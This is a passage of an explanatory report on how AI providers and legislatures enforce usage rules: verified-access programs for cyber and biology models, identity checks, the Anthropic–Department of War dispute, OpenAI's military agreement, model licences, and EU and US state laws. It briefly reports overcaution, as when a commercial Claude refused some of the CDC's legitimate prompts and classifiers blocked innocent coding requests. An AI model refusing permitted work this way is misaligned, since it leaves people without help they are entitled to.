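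Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had spent two weeks working with the company. A content-based safeguard had replaced the ban on foreigners. The new classifier flagged more innocent requests during routine coding, but an engineer in Lyon whose request it blocked could still use Fable 5 for other work.

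### Professions

Providers also use identity to let people in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organizations so they could repair their own systems. The company put the number at roughly 50, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported about 40. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company invited about 150 more organizations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), those invited included power, water and healthcare businesses, and reportedly NATO.

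This was a very strict user-class rule, because anyone outside the group had no access. CyberScoop reported at the time that Anthropic would not offer models of this class to the public because it lacked adequate safeguards. A week later, the company thought its safeguards were good enough and released Fable 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On Fable, classifiers look for dangerous cybersecurity work, and the system hands a blocked request to a weaker model. Anthropic set these classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can use it. This kind of verified access combines both types of rule. The content-based rule applies to everyone by default, and the provider relaxes it for people it has checked.

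Checking who users are helps because it changes the estimated chance of harm before anyone reads the request. In the earlier example of a doubtful alarm, a harmful use did 100 times as much damage as a legitimate use did good, so refusing made sense if the chance of harm was above about 1%. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of unverified people who ask for a working attack on some software mean harm, compared with 0.05% of verified professionals. The provider should refuse the first group and help the second, even if their requests are identical. If the harm were 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%, and the provider should refuse the professionals too. A provider might therefore want stronger evidence from users before helping with more dangerous work.

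#### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's program for security workers has had three levels since October 2026. The second and third levels allow penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it allows** | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing attack code | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
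| **Who may apply** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Main evidence** | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of an established security program or testing business | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
| **Number of users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None, and the US government takes part in each review |

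Anthropic can easily check some of this evidence independently, such as a testing firm's listing in a public register of accredited companies or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. It relies largely on the applicant's word when organizations attest that they have certain security controls, or when in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

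Approval doesn't remove every limit. All three levels prohibit extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and approved users may still be blocked by mistake. A security firm also needs separate permission to use the program for clients.

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began earlier in 2026 and is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. Axios contrasted it with the Mythos Preview release because OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to defenders. But access at its most powerful level was still narrow in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber would at first go to a small number of approved customers.

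OpenAI judges applications on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor has little to do with honesty. The only technician at a small-town library may be as trustworthy as a bank's security chief, but can do far less for everyone else's security. In OpenAI's coding app, approved users turn on reduced refusals for individual requests, so the ordinary safeguards can stay in place for the rest of their work.

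Both companies have similar programs for biology. Fable 5.1 sends questions about life sciences research and development to Anthropic's Opus models, but scientists in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, can use Mythos 5.1 for such work. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls.

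#### Who is left out

The terms favour established organizations. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get only the lowest level of Anthropic's cyber program. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Two experienced testers who left a large firm to start their own would have to wait a year, unless they could get an accreditation or similar proof sooner.

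Access has also depended on nationality. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of American organizations while it discussed wider access with the US government. A Norwegian hospital had the same need to defend itself as one in Ohio, but no certificate would have qualified it for access.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an essay by a practitioner, compares Anthropic's program to banks' know-your-customer checks, with extra scrutiny for customers whose work looks risky. The essay questions whether Anthropic is trying to prevent harm or to protect itself from lawsuits. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

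According to SecurityBrief, security companies also complain that criminals don't face the same restrictions. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a firm with verified access, said attackers had "never waited for permission to use powerful AI". The complaint is only partly right, because Claude's safeguards apply to criminals too, and a criminal is less likely than Lambert to pass the checks. But criminals can use a stolen account or a downloaded model, while an honest tester who fails the checks may feel bound to respect the refusal.

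Better content-based rules can reduce the number of people who need to apply for access. Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but not to write attacks that exploit them. A programmer who only wants to find vulnerabilities in her own website no longer needs to prove that she is a security professional. Together with other improvements to the classifiers, this change cut interruptions per session by about 60% for users of Anthropic's coding tool.

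### What identity checks cost

Identity checks create records that someone can steal. Discord, a chat platform, said in October 2025 that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that reviewed appeals about users' ages. People whom an age classifier had misjudged therefore risked having their documents stolen when they tried to correct the error.

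OpenAI's age prediction doesn't require a document from most people, but it examines adults' behaviour to find minors. Users with verified access may also be monitored more after the check. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the 30-day data retention introduced with Fable 5 also applies to Mythos models by default. A freelance researcher may therefore have to give up anonymity and some confidentiality to get fewer refusals.

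Others have no document to show. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official identification. A refugee who lost her passport could fail Anthropic's identity check despite years of experience in network security. A universal content rule would treat her like everyone else. (American courts have allowed some laws that require age checks and blocked others, partly because of such burdens on adults.)

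Finally, a check shows who signed up, but someone else may use the account later. If a mother and her 14-year-old son share a ChatGPT account, the software has to treat them as the same age, which either leaves the son without protections for minors or restricts the mother.

Shared access is more dangerous when an account can be used to write attack code. Anthropic limits how many users an organization can have at the two higher levels and cuts off the whole organization's access if it exceeds the limit. It also requires organizations to replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. Anthropic described a three-week attack that used a stolen key. Weekly replacement would have shortened that attack if the criminals had no way to get the next key. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. These precautions make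 it harder for outsiders to share an account, but a colleague can still use an approved user's computer.

### What can be checked and what is only declared

Some facts about a user leave a trail that a stranger can inspect. Others exist only in what the user tells the provider.

| Attribute | What can establish it | What the provider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Age | An identity document, or roughly a face or pattern of use | That the same person is using the account |
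| Location | A phone number or internet address, though neither is conclusive | That nobody is relaying the connection |
| Nationality | A passport | That the person holds no second nationality |
| Company ownership | Registers and shareholder records | That no hidden owner stands behind the named ones |
| Profession | A certificate, public register or record of past work | That the person is using the model for that profession |
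| Permission for a particular test | Confirmation from the system's owner | Usually the permission itself, if the provider doesn't contact the owner |
| Intention | Nothing at sign-up | Everything |

Age is therefore a fairly good basis for a user-class rule if the provider is willing to demand documents. Without them, it is a poor basis for users near the age limit. Ownership is a workable basis for companies that file honest accounts. A provider can check nationality, but it can't start immediately if it hasn't done so in advance, as Anthropic found in June.

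Profession is the most useful of these attributes for separating identical requests, but it doesn't establish what the user intends to do, which is what the provider most wants to know. A certified tester with a genuine passport and a respectable employer can still attack a system without its owner's permission. Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of its cyber program, but an attacker can comply with that wording by not stating their intent. Providers therefore still have to monitor what users do after admitting them.

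## Who can check a ban when the provider cannot see the use?

Some customers, including armies and intelligence agencies, run AI models on systems that the provider can't monitor. If such a customer promises not to use a model for mass surveillance, the provider mostly has to trust the customer to keep that promise.

### Who sees what

A provider sees the most when people use its model on its own service, such as ChatGPT. A bank might instead run the model through its own cloud account and keep the records there. A government can have contractors install the model on a classified network. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer.

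| Where the model runs | What the provider can see | What a regulator can see | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | Requests, answers and account history | Records it can compel the provider to produce | Answers to their own test requests |
| The customer's private cloud | What the contract allows, perhaps only billing and volume | Records it can compel the customer to produce | Whatever the customer publishes |
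| A classified network | In Claude's case, not even the requests | What inspectors and legislators with clearance may read | Leaks and court filings |
| Downloaded weights | At most, who downloaded them | Nothing until it finds the user | Whatever the user publishes |

Regulators can compel companies to hand over information, which outsiders can't do. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security of its models, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A regulator with similar powers could demand records of how a company enforces its usage policy. But a regulator can't obtain records that nobody kept, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home may keep none.

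### OpenAI drops its military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. That day, OpenAI rewrote the policy, keeping the rule on weapons but removing the one on the military. OpenAI didn't announce the removal, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). In its changelog, OpenAI still describes the rewrite only as making the policies clearer and giving more guidance on particular services.

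OpenAI said its old ban was too broad. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it wasn't clear whether a ban on "military" uses allowed this. The complaint is reasonable, since a ban on the whole domain also covers an army's payroll. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new rule was too narrow. A weapon depends on command systems and other infrastructure, and a company could help with all of these while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

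OpenAI's old ban on military use was also easier for outsiders to check. A contract with the Pentagon would itself have been evidence of a violation, whereas checking a ban on weapons requires finding out what the Pentagon did with the model. But even a clear ban may go unenforced. In 2023, OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the military ban, and custom versions of ChatGPT suggested that American military personnel were already using it for paperwork.

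OpenAI has since brought the domain back into its policy as a review requirement. Since November 20, 2026, nobody may use its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement without its approval. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. This is a form of verified access for governments. At least for agencies that apply, enforcement doesn't depend on finding violations among millions of accounts.

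### Anthropic's two limits

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic made these models for national security customers and allowed uses that its ordinary policy restricts, including offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the department obeyed the limits on use. The best evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between them. Anthropic can't view the department's prompts. Software on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. The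 court called the limits "purely contractual".

In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those too. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

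Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He said AI models aren't yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, though he allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. On surveillance, he objected that the law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent that.

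On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

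The department's main argument was about who decides. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit. If that account is right, the worry is understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

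Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use, but Michael still cited the incident as a reason for distrust. A customer that treats a question as a threat is a serious problem for a contractual ban, because a provider that can't see prompts has few ways to check on a customer except to ask somebody.

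### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI reached its own deal on the day Trump expelled Anthropic. The deal has the same two limits, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that OpenAI's limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they don't rest on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the department. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

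The cloud requirement is the easiest part to check. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, for example inside a drone. An inspector could check for such copies without reading any prompts. But the requirement doesn't prevent a drone with a reliable data link from taking instructions from a model in a data center, or a person from approving a model's list of targets so quickly that the approval means little.

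Surveillance is harder to detect. Suppose an analyst uploads a million phone-location records and asks which phones visited a particular mosque. A classifier could recognize a request to track people, but it might not be able to tell whether the phones belong to Americans or whether a court approved the search, because the records may not include those facts. OpenAI's cleared staff might know more, but the announcement doesn't explain what they are allowed to see, and they couldn't simply tell the public about classified work.

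OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published contract clause forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says later changes in the law won't weaken its limits because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published excerpts give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy".

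After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause on March 2 that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause explicitly covers commercially acquired data, which answers much of Amodei's objection. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. But the word "intentionally" leaves out unintended surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries in the negotiations was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

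Outsiders can't tell which company got the better terms. Jeremy Lewin, a US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise Anthropic rejected, but OpenAI says its contract has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so nobody could verify its claims.

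### A contract, a technical limit or the law

Each of these approaches puts a different person in a position to notice a violation.

The customer is usually the one who can check whether a contractual ban is being followed. Such a ban still has some value. Officials who know that a contract forbids something may refuse to do it, and the department's lawyers can read the contract. The department would have had little reason to fight over the two limits if it had thought they would make no difference. But Anthropic could end a contract only if it learned of a violation, and it had no reliable way to learn of one.

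A technical limit gives the provider some ability to check, but also some control, which the department said it feared from Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails or disable the model in the middle of an operation. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access to deployed models. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers while the military is using the system. The department therefore accepted more outside control from OpenAI than it had under Claude Gov, which makes its technical objection to Anthropic hard to believe. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

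Technical limits also block some legitimate uses. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A public health agency can usually wait for a fix, but a unit in combat may not be able to.

The strongest argument for a promise to obey the law is that it leaves the decision to elected officials. Hegseth argued that the American people and their commander-in-chief should decide how the military fights, "not unelected tech executives". In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI likewise says that the limits on government use of AI should come from "accountable democratic institutions". Another advantage is that courts, congressional committees and inspectors general can investigate an illegal wiretap, while none of them has a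 general duty to enforce Anthropic's usage policy.

A promise to do only what is legal adds no protection where the law provides none, as with purchased location data. It also lets the government change the limit by changing its own policy. For surveillance, a specific contractual ban gives more protection on paper than a promise to obey the law, although fewer people can check it. Combining the two would be better, for example by having an inspector general report on whether the department keeps to its contracts.

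### Where the dispute stands

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts have reached different results. On August 27, 2026, the California court set aside the supply-chain-risk designation under the first law and ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

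The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no "kill switch", but it was worried about future models, because Anthropic shapes each new version in training and the department can't use old versions forever. The department therefore has its own verification problem. It tests each model before use, but tests can't cover every situation, and it can't predict how a model will behave in a war by reading the model's weights.

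The department responded with a category ban of its own. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority approved of Hegseth choosing a "clean break" over a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". This is the usual defence of a crude rule, that checking each case is too burdensome. Like many crude rules, the ban is also overbroad, since it covers intelligence summaries and logistics as well as anything related to the two disputed uses. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label. If other companies draw that conclusion, future military contracts may contain few prohibitions for anyone to check.

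On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record since 2018 suggests it will probably rehear the case. The exclusion remains in force for now.

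### When the exceptions are private

Anthropic's public usage policy prohibits weapons development, tracking people without their consent and "battlefield management". The policy also allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if the company judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harm.

There is a good case for such exceptions. An intelligence agency does lawful work, such as tracking a foreign army's trucks, that Anthropic wouldn't want to permit for a stalker or a private militia. Without exceptions, the company would have to refuse the agency or relax the rule for everyone.

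However, the exceptions make the ban much harder for outsiders to check. If a journalist discovers that an army uses Claude to track trucks, the public policy alone won't show whether the army broke the rules, because a private contract may permit that use. The journalist would also need to see the contract. OpenAI's approval system creates the same difficulty, because a police force that uses ChatGPT in investigations might have permission or might be violating the policy.

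It would help if companies disclosed which prohibitions they have relaxed for which kinds of agency, which they could do without revealing any operation. The lawsuit has already made public the main restrictions in Anthropic's terms with the Department of War, but other government customers' terms may never come before a court.

### One ban enforced, another avoided

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a provider can enforce a ban on a use it can't see. In August 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but an earlier review by the company had found no evidence that the military had broken them.

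After the new report, Microsoft investigated again, using its own business records and not the customer's files. The records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. That September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

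It is encouraging that billing and storage records were useful once somebody knew what to look for. But the first review had missed the problem, and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft acted. The ban probably did little to stop the surveillance, though it did stop Microsoft from hosting it.

San Francisco prohibited its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but officers got around the ban by asking outside agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that they had requested at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring department. San Francisco's police department said its officers' requests had violated the ban, but the city did not penalize the department.

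This is evasion by proxy, and rules that cover one agency but not its neighbors are particularly vulnerable to it. OpenAI's agreement could be vulnerable too, because the NSA can't use the service without a new contract, but another office in the department might run an analysis and pass the NSA the results. There is no evidence that this has happened, though OpenAI would have trouble detecting it because the request would come from an approved office. The searches in San Francisco and Austin became public because reporters can obtain police records, but they can't get records from classified offices as easily.

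### Licences for downloaded models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can put use restrictions in the licence. The licence lets people copy and run the model on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them can lose that permission. Some licences also require people who modify the model to pass the same restrictions on to their own users.

These licences are common. In a 2024 survey of 30 developers, Klyman found that 12 openly released the weights of their main models. More than 3,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence. Many of these were adapted versions, and each adaptation puts another person between the original developer and the eventual user.

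Public examples of enforcement are rare, and one of the best known shows how little a developer can do. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had described building a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it had no account to close, and suing a foreign army for breach of a licence would probably have achieved nothing. The violation became known only because the researchers had published a paper about it.

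Days later, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The licence probably affected these customers more than the Chinese researchers, because a defense contractor's lawyers would have read it and told the company to wait for permission. So the restriction mainly deterred users with a reputation or assets to lose, who are often the ones a developer worries about least. It may still be worth having, because it takes little effort to include and gives a developer grounds to refuse support to a company that violates it.

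### How outsiders can check

Several methods can test whether people follow a rule, but each works for only some kinds of rule.

| Method | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Content-based rules on public services | Private versions, and violations visible only across an account |
| Researchers' access to real conversations | Content-based rules, including how often the provider makes mistakes | Uses outside the sample or the provider's view |
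| Audits | User-class bans and technical limits such as cloud-only use | What people do with the output |
| Logs that an inspector can read | Use-domain bans, if the entries show the purpose | Work that moved to another system |
| Transparency reports | Whether the provider enforces a rule at all | Violations the provider never found |
| Whistleblowers | Use-domain bans on closed systems | How common violations are |

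Testing a ban with prompts costs little and needs nobody's cooperation, as the newspaper tests of ChatGPT's campaign ban showed. But a reporter can pose as a campaign volunteer much more easily than as the Department of War, and ChatGPT's public version may not behave like the one on a classified network. OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a good-faith researcher could lose an account for checking whether the company enforces its own rules. Klyman argues more generally that strict enforcement of usage policies can keep researchers out. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test what it refuses, but such tests don't show whether other people obey the licence.

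With access to real conversations, researchers could measure things they can't measure with test prompts, such as how many innocent campaign volunteers a classifier blocks. The provider would have to protect users' privacy, perhaps by letting researchers run their analysis on its computers and take away only the totals. But the sample would still leave out customers whose records the provider doesn't hold.

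Auditors can check facts about a system without learning what every user typed. They could confirm that the Department of War has no copy of OpenAI's model outside the cloud, or trace the shareholders of a company that wants to use Claude. For military use, they would need security clearances and enough technical skill to understand what they were inspecting. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offered government oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. These bodies probably need the help, but an inspector who learned the subject from OpenAI shouldn't rely on OpenAI alone when judging its products.

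Logs may be the most neglected way to check a ban on classified systems. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. An inspector general with access could look for unusual patterns in the scores and then read the related prompts, if the department had kept them. The inspector could report to Congress in secret and publish only whether the department had kept to the contract. A score for risky wording wouldn't prove that a search targeted Americans, so the logs would also need to record which office made each request and under what legal authority.

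Transparency reports depend on what the provider can see. OpenAI could publish its report on the Russian operation because the operators used ChatGPT on OpenAI's own service. It could not write such a report about a model running on someone else's computers. Voluntary disclosure can also end without warning, as when Google removed its archive of European political ads.

On closed systems, whistleblowers are often the only remaining check. The reporting on Unit 8200 relied partly on people who knew what the unit was doing, which Microsoft's own review had missed. A whistleblower can explain a project's purpose, which a prompt or a storage bill may not reveal. But people who disclose classified information risk prison, and an analyst who sees only one part of a surveillance program may not realize that it breaks a contract, especially if the contract is secret.

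## How do legislatures and courts treat the two kinds of rule?

European and American lawmakers have tried both category bans and content-based rules for AI. A company that suspects a customer of breaking its usage policy can often do little more than ask the customer about it. A legislature can let inspectors demand records and impose fines, but it still has to define what it prohibits.

### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

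The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as building a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. These uses remain legal if the companies involved meet conditions such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

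Elections are on the high-risk list. A system intended to influence how people vote will have to meet the conditions, but a tool that only helps with campaign logistics won't. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between a campaign's internal work and its messages to voters, but it forbids mass campaign messages outright.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans, among other practices, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that the technology works reliably and thought employees and students were in a weak position to refuse it. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

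Small details can determine whether the ban applies. The table uses examples from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

| Use | Does the ban cover it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | No | A smile is a visible expression, not an inferred emotion |
| Software concludes from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Yes | It infers an emotion |
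| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | Yes | They are at work |
| The same call centre tracks its customers' anger | No | The customers are not at work |
| Software infers emotions from what someone writes | No | Text is not biometric data |
| Software infers an employee's emotions from how they type | Yes | Typing patterns are biometric data |
| An employer screens its staff for burnout | Yes | The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing |
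| A device detects boredom in someone handling dangerous chemicals | No, if the employer uses the data for nothing else | The safety exception |

An employer therefore appears to be allowed to transcribe the calls and look for anger in the transcripts instead of analysing voices. But the Commission says a company can't escape the ban by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" rather than an emotion.

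The guidelines also let a call centre use emotion recognition to train its staff, as long as the results don't reach the people who decide on promotions. An inspector would have to find out who received the results, because the software could be identical whether the use was allowed or banned.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can detect emotions, or one that detects moods. It notes that the guidelines treat intentions like emotions, although the ban mentions only emotions. The guidelines are non-binding, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), so a court could read the ban differently.

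Still, the ban saves regulators some work. An inspector doesn't need to establish that the software misread an employee or that anyone suffered as a result, and an employer can't defend itself by showing that the software is accurate. By contrast, the Hungarian data protection authority decided the Budapest Bank case in 2022 under general privacy law. The bank had used AI to analyse emotions in voices, and the authority had to weigh the bank's interests against those of the people it analysed before ordering it to stop. That method was slower, but it also protected the bank's customers, whom the new ban doesn't cover.

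### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Earlier that year, Grok had caused an international outcry by producing thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

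The new bans prohibit the sale of apps for undressing people in photographs without their consent. They cover a general image model only if it predictably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's examples include refusal training and content classifiers. A general model's legality can therefore depend on how well its provider enforces a content-based rule. The provider also has to keep up with its competitors, because the regulation measures safeguards against the state of the art.

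The same regulation postponed the conditions on high-risk uses because technical standards weren't ready and many countries hadn't set up the authorities they needed. The conditions on the uses in Annex III moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025 and didn't have to wait for technical standards. A call centre, for example, already can't track its employees' anger, but the high-risk conditions on tracking its customers' anger won't apply until December 2027.

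A provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls within a high-risk area. It must document its reasons, give them to authorities on request, and enter the system in a public database. The 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to enter. The EU says this makes the requirement more proportionate, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that it will make systems harder for civil society to track.

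Enforcement of the bans has barely started. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules apply from August 2, 2026, though the Future of Privacy Forum puts the start a year earlier. In May the Commission reported that countries were still choosing their authorities and had little practical experience with the bans. Some people it consulted wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to areas such as migration, but the Commission saw no evidence yet that the conditions for high-risk systems would be insufficient there.

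Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026, "First inspections for prohibited AI practices completed"). Some other countries may have no one to carry out inspections. Just before the ban on undressing apps took effect at the start of December, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

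### AI therapy in Illinois and companion chatbots in California

The EU does not specifically ban therapy chatbots. According to the Commission's report, a chatbot sold to treat a mental illness would probably have to meet the rules for medical devices, and one that manipulates people in harmful ways may break Article 5. Most other self-help chatbots are not on the high-risk list, though they must disclose that they are AI. Two American states adopted laws specifically for such chatbots in 2025.

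Illinois chose a use-domain ban that prohibits anyone from using AI to provide therapy, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a statement from IDFPR, the state's professional licensing department. Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and maintain records, as Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy* explains. They may not let it conduct therapy with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts.

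California allows companion chatbots but imposes duties on the companies that run them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

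| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Who enforces it** | The licensing department | Injured users, who can sue |
| **What a violation costs** | Up to $10,000 | The user's losses or $1,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees |
| **How a provider could fall outside it** | Offer "self-help" without claiming to provide therapy | Use the chatbot only for a purpose such as customer service |
| **What could show its effects** | The department's investigations and penalties | Annual reports, starting in July 2027 |

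Like a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Illinois law can be enforced against conduct the public can see. Anyone can report an advertisement for AI therapy, so the department doesn't need to read private conversations. But a company can remove the word "therapy" from its advertisement without changing the chatbot, and the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

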